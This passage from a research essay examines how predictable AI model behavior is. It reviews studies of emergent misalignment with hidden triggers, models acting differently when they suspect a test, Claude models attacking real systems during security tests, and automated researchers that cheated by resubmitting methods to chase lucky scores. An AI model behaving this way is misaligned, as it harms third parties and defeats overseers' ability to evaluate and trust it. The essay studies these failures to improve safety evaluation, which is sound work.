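Such a test would also need an agreed way to score the answers. A million responses are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. An alignment cutoff of 20 or 40 could have given a different misalignment rate for the same answers.

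Schreiber and Goldstein checked their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, against another model on 100 responses. Agreement was moderate, at 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same responses again, it gave identical scores 94% of the time. The judge therefore adds little noise, but it may still be consistently wrong, and scoring more responses wouldn't correct that.

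Other researchers have found specific errors in how misalignment is measured. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed to become misaligned after training on ordinary, harmless data. When people read the answers, they found that the usual method had overestimated the effect by counting several kinds of response that weren't misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a judge can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behavior. It also found that two models could misbehave at similar overall rates but in very different ways, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behavior.

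A judge's errors matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks, the judge will flag 100 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags will be false alarms. Something like this happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for sabotage. A judge model flagged some transcripts, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

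When a referee asked for a larger set of questions, Betley and colleagues answered that the exact size of the effect was not very important, because it varied with the model and the prompt. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that the effect exists. But it leaves a forecaster without a definite number to predict, whereas a finished training run has a definite loss.

### Tests that come back clean

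The strongest evidence that feedback on behavior can mislead comes from attempts to fix emergent misalignment. Two proposed fixes are to mix good examples in with the bad training examples and to train the model on good examples afterward. Both seem to work when researchers ask the model the usual test questions again.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight original questions, both in the standard wording and with an added instruction to put the answer in a template that looked like Python code and so resembled the insecure training examples.

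| Model | Standard wording, all mixes up to 90% insecure code | Code template, 20% insecure code | Code template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be an everyday topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

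Later training on good examples did not reliably remove the problem either. After 10,000 such examples, models could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues also revised one of the original findings. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes had seemed safe, but GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained similar educational wording. Betley and Evans worked on both studies, so the people who knew the effect best had at first drawn the wrong conclusion from their own test.

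The missing feedback in these experiments was not rare in the right context. A tester who asked about fishing trips 100 times would probably have seen eight or nine bad answers. A tester who asked the eight standard questions 100 times each would have seen none in 800 answers, and could have used the rule of three to put the rate below about 0.4%, which would have been correct only for the standard questions.

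A developer who relies on such tests can learn the wrong lesson from experience. If training the model on good examples makes misaligned answers disappear from the test several times in a row, the method will seem reliable. Early stopping may carry a similar risk. Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts on two models whose training they had stopped early. One resisted the prompts about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the other, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

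This mismatch makes the environment wicked. The scarcity of feedback makes it worse, because a developer who rarely sees serious failures in real use has few chances to notice that the tests were wrong. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues are small and artificial, though, and the cures did reduce misalignment even when the trigger was present. Because triggers tend to resemble the training data, researchers can also search for triggers, at least if they know what the bad examples in that data were.

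### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, its developers will underestimate how badly it behaves in real use.

Souly and colleagues tried to measure how often this recognition occurs. They had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures include only suspicions the models stated.

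Souly and colleagues made their tests more convincing by imitating the software that programmers use to work with Claude. Another model played the user and could rewind the conversation if the model under test became suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that rewinding might sometimes lead to a conversation in which the model was still suspicious but showed it less, although they expect the effect to be small.

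They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real work at the institute, and asked which was the test. For ordinary programming tasks, even the best model was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models were better at recognizing the sabotage tests, perhaps because the tasks looked unusual. Better software can't fully solve this problem, because a situation with high stakes and a tempting opportunity may look like a test even when it is real.

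Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent real use fairly well if the kind of task that makes a model suspicious in the laboratory also makes it suspicious in real use. Models can mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models affected real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a setup error made this untrue. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and carried on recklessly.

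In those cases, believing in a test seems to have made the models behave worse. People usually worry that models will behave better when they think someone is testing them. Since the bias can go either way, a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is somewhat worse than the test results.

In July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute, the attack caused no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the situation and changed what it told the model. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said that it would be harmful, so its stated opinion would have been a poor basis for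 predicting its behavior.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at spotting tests, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone. The behavior of the model that ignored the warning is also hard to interpret, because it may not have believed what it was told.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident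 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If METR is right, a forecaster could correctly predict "no catastrophe" year after year without knowing much about the models' dispositions, because the prediction would hold both for a well-meaning model and for a malicious one that isn't capable enough to do great damage. The difference would only become visible in a more capable model, and the forecaster's past success would be least useful at that point.

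### Predicting a model by consulting oneself

People who lack reliable cues to a model's behavior still have intuitions about it, which may come partly from their own preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025 and gave them nine economic decisions, such as how much of a sum to bet or to share with a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same nine situations and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of the model, GPT-4o.

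In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed individual tastes, so participants who were generous themselves expected a more generous chatbot. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

prediction = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average person's choice + *r* × (model's choice − average person's choice)

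A participant who understood the model perfectly would have *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. In an invented example, the average person gives away 30 of 100 tokens and the model gives away 50. If *ρ* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.25, a participant who would give 10 predicts that the model will give 27, and one who would give 50 predicts 43. Their predictions differ by 16 tokens only because their own preferences differ, and both predictions are too low.

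In September 2025 the team asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. They relied on their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were considerably more accurate. In lens model terms, a person's own choice is a fairly valid cue to what other people will do but a much poorer one for GPT-4o. Because relying on their own preferences works well for predicting other humans, people may be unjustifiably confident when they predict a machine the same way.

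Participants who had used AI more did not predict GPT-4o any better. Exposure may not be enough to build skill, because ordinary use rarely gives people feedback on their forecasts. They ask a chatbot for help without first writing down what they expect it to do, and they see only one answer rather than the average over thousands.

The participants were members of the public who used AI two days a week on average, and the decisions concerned money, not deception or sabotage. The experiment also had GPT-4o answer immediately, without reasoning. So it doesn't show that AI researchers project their own preferences onto models when they predict dangerous behavior. It does suggest a way to test this, which is to ask researchers what they would do in a scenario before asking what the model will do, and check whether the two answers are correlated.

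### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Formulas may do better than intuition here, as they did for loss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If a test records only whether the model failed, a prompt that fails once in 50 attempts and one that fails once in a billion will usually both look safe. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with the behavior in question.

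Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of prompts will include worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it, which amounts to

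−ln *Q*(*n*) = *k* · *n*^(−*c*)

where *k* and *c* come from the fit. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The left side falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Someone who assumed that the worst prompt in real use would be no worse than the worst in a test of 1,000 would be wrong by a factor of more than 160.

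Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

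A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is much less accurate than forecasts of loss, which are off by 1% or less, but it can still help a developer decide whether to release a model. The developer may only need to know whether a failure will happen about once a year or a thousand times a day, and for that the forecast is far better than the observation that nothing went wrong in a test. The method has also predicted how often models would take actions to gain power, so it is not limited to requests for forbidden information.

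The method's main limitation, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. This was true by design in their experiments, because the same model wrote both sets. They suggest that data from a trial release could make the two more similar, though users may still change what they ask over time. The method therefore addresses the scarcity of feedback but not the differences between test prompts and real ones. For example, if no test prompt mentions the sea, the ten worst prompts may give little warning of a model that turns malicious on fishing trips.

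Testers can reduce the mismatch by basing tests on records of real use. Souly and colleagues did this on a small scale when they summarized tasks from the institute's own work with Claude and had models redo them in a simulated setting. Those were the ordinary programming tasks that models could hardly distinguish from real work. A developer could use such replays to forecast a failure rate before a release, then compare it with the rate among real users a few months later. If developers published these comparisons, researchers would learn how far to trust a test, at least for failures common enough to appear in both the replays and real use.

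## Is the outcome unpredictable, or have experts had too little feedback?

Experts may have predicted poorly because there was no pattern to learn, or because they had too little feedback to learn one. Researchers can look for an unlearned pattern by giving a learner many more past outcomes and testing it on new cases. If the learner now predicts better from the same cues, there was a pattern it had not learned before.

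If the learner doesn't improve, the outcome may still be predictable. The learner may be too weak, have the wrong cues, or need ten times as many outcomes. Measuring the noise floor would then show how much of the error is due to chance.

This test is hard to run on people because they take years to gain experience and can't then be retested without it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from language models. If a model predicts outcomes successfully, that shows a regularity exists, but not that a person could learn it.

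### Past experiments as added feedback

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Each experiment changed something about how a model was trained or run, such as the learning rate or the mix of data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of experiments it had not seen, once from only a description of the setup and the proposed change, and once with records of earlier experiments in the same setup as well.

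The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and results, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 for random guessing.

| What the experiments measured | Past experiments supplied | Correlation without them | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, ordinary language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining loss, diffusion model (which can fill in many tokens at once) | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
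| Score on competition math | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Score on programming problems | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speed of running a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.506 to 0.774. The predictor and the test cases were the same both times, so the improvement must have come from the records. More reasoning helped much less than the records did. In the first setup, increasing Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

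With the records, the average correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.84 for the two loss setups and from 0.46 to 0.66 for the two benchmark setups, which widens the gap between them. But the benchmark setups had fewer records, especially for programming, so this doesn't show that benchmark scores are less regular than loss.

Experience from other setups helped less. When Wang and colleagues supplied only records from four other pretraining setups, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Such experience can also mislead. A simple method that copied the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve one model's loss, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But this model already used Muon, and the variant made its loss worse, as Claude had predicted without any records.

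Learners benefit from past outcomes partly by learning what is typical. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on logs of 497,056 machine learning programs. It predicted the validation score of new programs to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the best of the much larger models that had no such training. But the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the old ones, and a rule based only on each task's most common result was right 55.2% of the time.

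### Experts against a trained system

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared a trained system with human experts at predicting which of two research ideas worked better. The two ideas had the same goal, such as getting a model to ignore its safety training, and forecasters read summaries that left out the results. Both ideas came from the same paper, which made it more likely that they were tested under similar conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks, of which there were at least three.

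The team gathered 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 newer ones for testing. Every test pair includes an idea published after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. Students checked the test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 of the test pairs. They had written 18.6 papers on average and spent about nine minutes on each pair. They were compared with a system that used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the 6,000 older pairs, and a tool that found and summarized relevant papers.

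| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

A lead of 29 to 22 is weak evidence. If the two results were independent samples, equally good forecasters would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy is about 50% to 78%. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the same system got 77% right on the full test set.

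The 60% figure for the best experts is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best expert in each topic by their results on these same pairs. If each topic had nine pairs and all five experts flipped coins, the best of the five would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than coin flippers would. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a coin flipper in a group of five, whose own vote counts toward the majority.

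The full test set gives much stronger evidence that outcomes follow patterns that can be learned. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 past pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%, with a margin of error of about two points on 1,585 test pairs. The model could search the same literature before and after training, so the improvement came from the added outcomes.

It is less clear what the model learned from them. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule, not 50%, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. An untrained model that contradicted itself on 30% of pairs and got 74% of the others right would score about 52%. In lens model terms, training may have made GPT-4.1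 more consistent as well as better at using the cues.

The same training helped an older model, GPT-3.5, much less, raising its accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7%. If Wen and colleagues had tried only GPT-3.5, they might have concluded that research outcomes are barely predictable. GPT-3.5 is a weaker model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so it may have lacked the background to learn from the examples.

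A person could work through 6,000 pairs too. At nine minutes a pair, that would take 900 hours, or about 23 working weeks. This is less than a tenth of the practice a chess master needs, but few researchers get that many clearly scored comparisons.

### What published results can teach

All these examples come from published papers, which usually report that their new method beat the older ones. A system could therefore score well just by picking the new method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Its accuracy also held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea.

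They then had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialized idea, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system got 81.3% of pairs right when the shortcut favored the winner and 68.5% when it favored the loser. It probably relied on some of these features, or on others correlated with them, but they don't explain most of its success.

None of these checks cover ideas that failed and were never published. Researchers who learn from the literature get selective feedback, like Hogarth's hiring manager. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from an earlier project, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 80%). Each comparison set a new idea against an existing method, so if most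 of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method might have done just as well.

Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 10,619 pairs from public leaderboards. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without this training. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best version of the small model got 67.5%. But on pairs outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no trained version reached 50%. GPT-5 did about as well on those pairs, so most of the advantage from the added feedback disappeared outside the field it came from.

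### Researchers on outcomes with little noise

*ArchitectureIQ*, a quiz by Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), comes closer to showing that human researchers miss regularities. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three ways to train a small neural network on it, and the test-taker predicts which will give the best result. The team kept only questions where the same choice won across ten random seeds, so chance can explain very few of the wrong answers.

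Ten machine learning researchers each answered 50 questions. They averaged 51.0%, and the best got 66.0%. Guessing would give 33.3%. A logistic regression fitted to past outcomes got 74.2% on the full quiz, using 87 features of the datasets and training methods. The questions therefore contained far more usable information than the average researcher used. However, the quiz was about tiny networks trained on artificial data, which researchers seldom work with, so it may understate their intuition about work they know well.

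A little feedback made no clear difference. Ten solved examples didn't reliably help language models, and the researchers didn't improve significantly as they went through the quiz. Ren and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 answer 50 new questions at a time and write down the rules it used, while a program tracked which rules led to correct answers. With 20 of these rules in its instructions, the much older GPT-4o did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 did without them. A person could read 20 rules in a few minutes, so it would be easy to test whether researchers can learn them too.

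### How much of the error is noise

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated the noise floor for one set of experiments. The benchmark tests how well people and models choose and interpret experiments while a separate model writes the code. In one part, language models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments in the same series and their results.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the series, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that average change. They capped each error at 2 to limit the effect of very large misses. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. They then repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and calculated that even a forecaster who knew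 the true average result would have an error of 0.211.

The models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which implies an error of about 0.41. Roughly half of that error is noise that feedback would not remove. The true share of noise is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding model might carry out the same instructions. The rest of the error could come from patterns the models haven't learned or from information they weren't given.

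Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to choose experiments, but did not measure how well humans predict results. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it had less basis for telling real improvements from lucky ones.

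A modest score is hard to interpret without a noise floor. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to programs for eight machine learning contests. The models received the current program, its score and the proposed change, but no record of past experiments. The team excluded 19 cases, mostly failed runs or missing predictions. On the rest, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an *R*² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. The worst, Kimi K3, had an *R*² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and Kimi K3 did so 69% of the time.

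The team ran each change only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half is chance. For 66 changes from another set, two models each implemented the change independently, and in 58 cases their versions gave nearly the same result. Differences in the code therefore seem to matter little, at least on the three tasks they checked.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because predictions rise more slowly than results. But all five models' predictions were too extreme for the information they had. A forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme values than the ones that occur. If its predictions are the best possible given that information, a result one unit higher goes with a prediction *R*² units higher on average. For Claude Opus 5.5, *R*² is 0.49, but the predictions rose by 0.61 units. When it predicted a change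 of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8 units.

### When the score is withheld

*TasteVal* also tested the effect of removing feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn took away the validation data and the scores, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. They measured each model's efficiency by comparing the computing time it needed to reach a given score with the time the best expert needed under normal conditions.

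Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, or about 49% of its normal level (95% interval 19% to 104%). Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 times to 0.057 times, or about 40% of its normal level (95% interval 13% to 110%). Neither drop was statistically significant, since both intervals include 100%. With only four tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated one.

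Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data were often a poor guide to scores on the hidden test. Developers who want a model to behave well after release face a similar problem, because they must build tests before they can see how people will use it.

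### Forecasting misalignment from past outcomes

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters feedback about behavior. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception or flattery, became clearly more common. Forecasters could learn from the results for the 12 weaker models, then had to predict the results for the five strongest on datasets they had not seen.

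Leading language models did poorly when just asked for a forecast, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A logistic regression fitted to past outcomes reached 0.80. Its inputs were how often the misbehavior had appeared in earlier experiments, how often the target model already showed it, and other models' ratings of how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. The people who failed to foresee emergent misalignment in the survey Evans describes had no record of past outcomes to learn from.

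The regression had different cues as well as more outcomes, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A language model that was trained on the outcomes but saw only the ordinary description of each case reached 0.68. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehavior indirectly, by how often a model picked the bad answer to multiple-choice questions. When they used their forecasting signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. Some of the predictability may therefore be specific to multiple-choice questions.

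### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed how much dense feedback can help with ten known alignment problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel as automated researchers. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

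The team also paid 28 human researchers, each with at least a year of AI safety experience, to propose methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

This is weak evidence about whose intuition is better. The humans had one attempt each, while the automated result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with noise, the top scorer would look better than it was by about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise. A fairer comparison would let the humans see their scores and try again, which would also test how much they learn from feedback.

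However, luck doesn't explain the improvement in behavior. The top automated method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. So for these ten problems, training changes behavior regularly enough for trial and error to work.

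Finding a method by trial and error doesn't require predicting that it will work, since someone with no foresight can try 150 methods and keep the best. The automated researchers did seem to learn from earlier results, though. On flattery, stopping them from reading one another's findings lowered the share of the possible improvement they achieved from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this compares single runs. Starting from a human expert's idea gave them no measurable advantage over choosing their own direction, in 30 runs of each.

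Both the amount of feedback and the number of benchmarks mattered. When the automated researchers optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Some also tried to exploit noise. The team caught 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The ten problems were suitable because researchers had already described and benchmarked them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that automated researchers have nothing to optimize when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so even a well-designed test would return few results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

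## Other causes of the difference in predictability

Low validity may be a circular explanation of why model behavior is hard to predict. Validity is low when cues are only weakly related to outcomes, and prediction from such cues is poor by definition. Kahneman and Klein are open to the same objection, because their evidence that long-range politics has almost no validity was that Tetlock's experts had failed to predict it.

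The objection holds whenever failed forecasts are the only evidence of low validity. Researchers can answer it by measuring regularity without using forecasts. They can repeat an experiment to see how much the result varies by chance, or put the same model in different contexts to see whether it behaves the same way. They can then ask how much feedback adds to the difference in predictability, and whether something else explains that difference better.

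### Measuring regularity without forecasters

Suppose researchers train two models by the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and compare their responses to many prompts. The correlation between the two sets of results, *r*, is the share of the variation that comes from the recipe and the prompts rather than from chance. A forecaster who knew everything about the recipe but nothing about the particular run could reach a correlation of at most √*r* with that run's results, or 0.9 when *r* is 0.81. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which prompts safety-trained models fail to refuse, and found a correlation of 0.81 after repeating pretraining on the same data and 0.98 after repeating only the later training.

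The ceiling helps show where a forecaster's errors come from. In an invented example, the ceiling is 0.9, the best known formula reaches 0.7, and experts reach 0.3. Chance keeps anyone from getting above 0.9. The formula falls short of the ceiling because it lacks cues that nobody has found or put into it. Experts fall short of the formula because they haven't learned some cues or don't apply them consistently, and feedback should help most with these errors. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on past research results, for instance, its predictions improved although the research was no more regular than before.

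Single refusals are fairly noisy. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, whether it refused, partly complied or complied changed at least once. Overall rates seem steadier. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training runs that differed only in seed had rates of unsafe answers within 2.3 percentage points of each other, and rates of needless refusals within 8 points. That comparison used only two seeds, so the true spread could be larger.

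*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the writing task affected models' choices far more than rewording the question or changing the temperature did. Five models chose between pairs of options, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The paper used some of these choices to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. Changing the context shifted these rates by a median factor of 2.47.

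An outcome that depends on context can still follow a pattern. All five models were more favorable than usual to countries of the Global South when they wrote a video script, and to countries of the Global North when they answered the bare question. A forecaster who knew the context could learn this pattern, but one who had seen only answers to bare questions would keep making errors in the same direction, however many answers they saw.

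Instructions can also affect behavior more than the choice of model does. *EigenBench* (2025) gave each of five models five personas, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The persona explained 79% of the variation in their scores for value alignment, and the model explained 21%. These shares depend on how different the personas were, but the 21% suggests that models have some tendencies that persist when their instructions change.

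Emergent misalignment seems less regular than early results implied. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and no change inside the models consistently marked its onset. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterward. A program could use that cue, but a researcher who only reads the model's answers can't see it.

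The reply to the circularity charge is incomplete for the most serious behavior. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results carry over. Because nobody can safely observe such behavior repeatedly, its regularity is unknown. Inferring from poor forecasts that it is irregular would still be circular.

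### Averages

Loss is an average over very many tokens, so chance differences between tokens largely cancel out. Averaging makes an outcome more regular without giving anyone more feedback. It has the same effect on behavior, which is why a model's refusal rate is steadier than its responses to single requests. Part of the difference in predictability may therefore come from comparing an average with particular events.

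But the average leaves out detail that matters for other predictions. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of their network for forecasting benchmark scores. All three received a model's earlier scores. The version also given the probability of every token did best on all ten of the popular benchmarks they list. The version given the average probability instead did worse on eight of the ten than the version given no token probabilities.

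### Formulas and intuition

Researchers forecast loss with formulas, but the people who failed to foresee emergent misalignment used their own judgment. The difference in predictability therefore reflects the forecasting methods as well as the outcomes being forecast.

Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas clearly beat people when validity is either very low or very high. When it is very low, people miss weak cues or use them inconsistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time. When it is very high, people can also do well, but their attention sometimes lapses. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, people did better in 8, and neither had an advantage in the other 65.

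Loss seems to belong at the high end of this range, so a formula's success in predicting it is weak evidence about researchers' intuition. A fairer test of the gradient would be to have researchers guess a final loss without seeing a fitted curve, and to try formulas on behavior too. Formulas have already predicted some behavior better than unaided judgment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, for example, a regression fitted to past results predicted misbehavior much better than leading language models that had only a description of each case.

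Kahneman and Klein note, however, that a formula requires the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Loss meets these requirements well while the training recipe stays the same. For behavior, researchers are often unsure which variables matter, and the models used to grade the answers make mistakes.

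Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that alignment has no law comparable to those for loss, and tries to measure some. For each risk, Canale estimates how much training it takes to bring a model's failures down to a fixed target, and fits

*B* = *a* · *N*^α

where *B* is the computation needed, *N* is the model's size, and *a* and α are fitted values. In models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for risky stated dispositions, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much corrective training. For false answers α was −0.05, so size made little difference. For sycophancy, or flattering users, the estimate was 0.89, which would mean nearly eight times as much training, but it was too uncertain to settle whether the work grows more slowly than the model.

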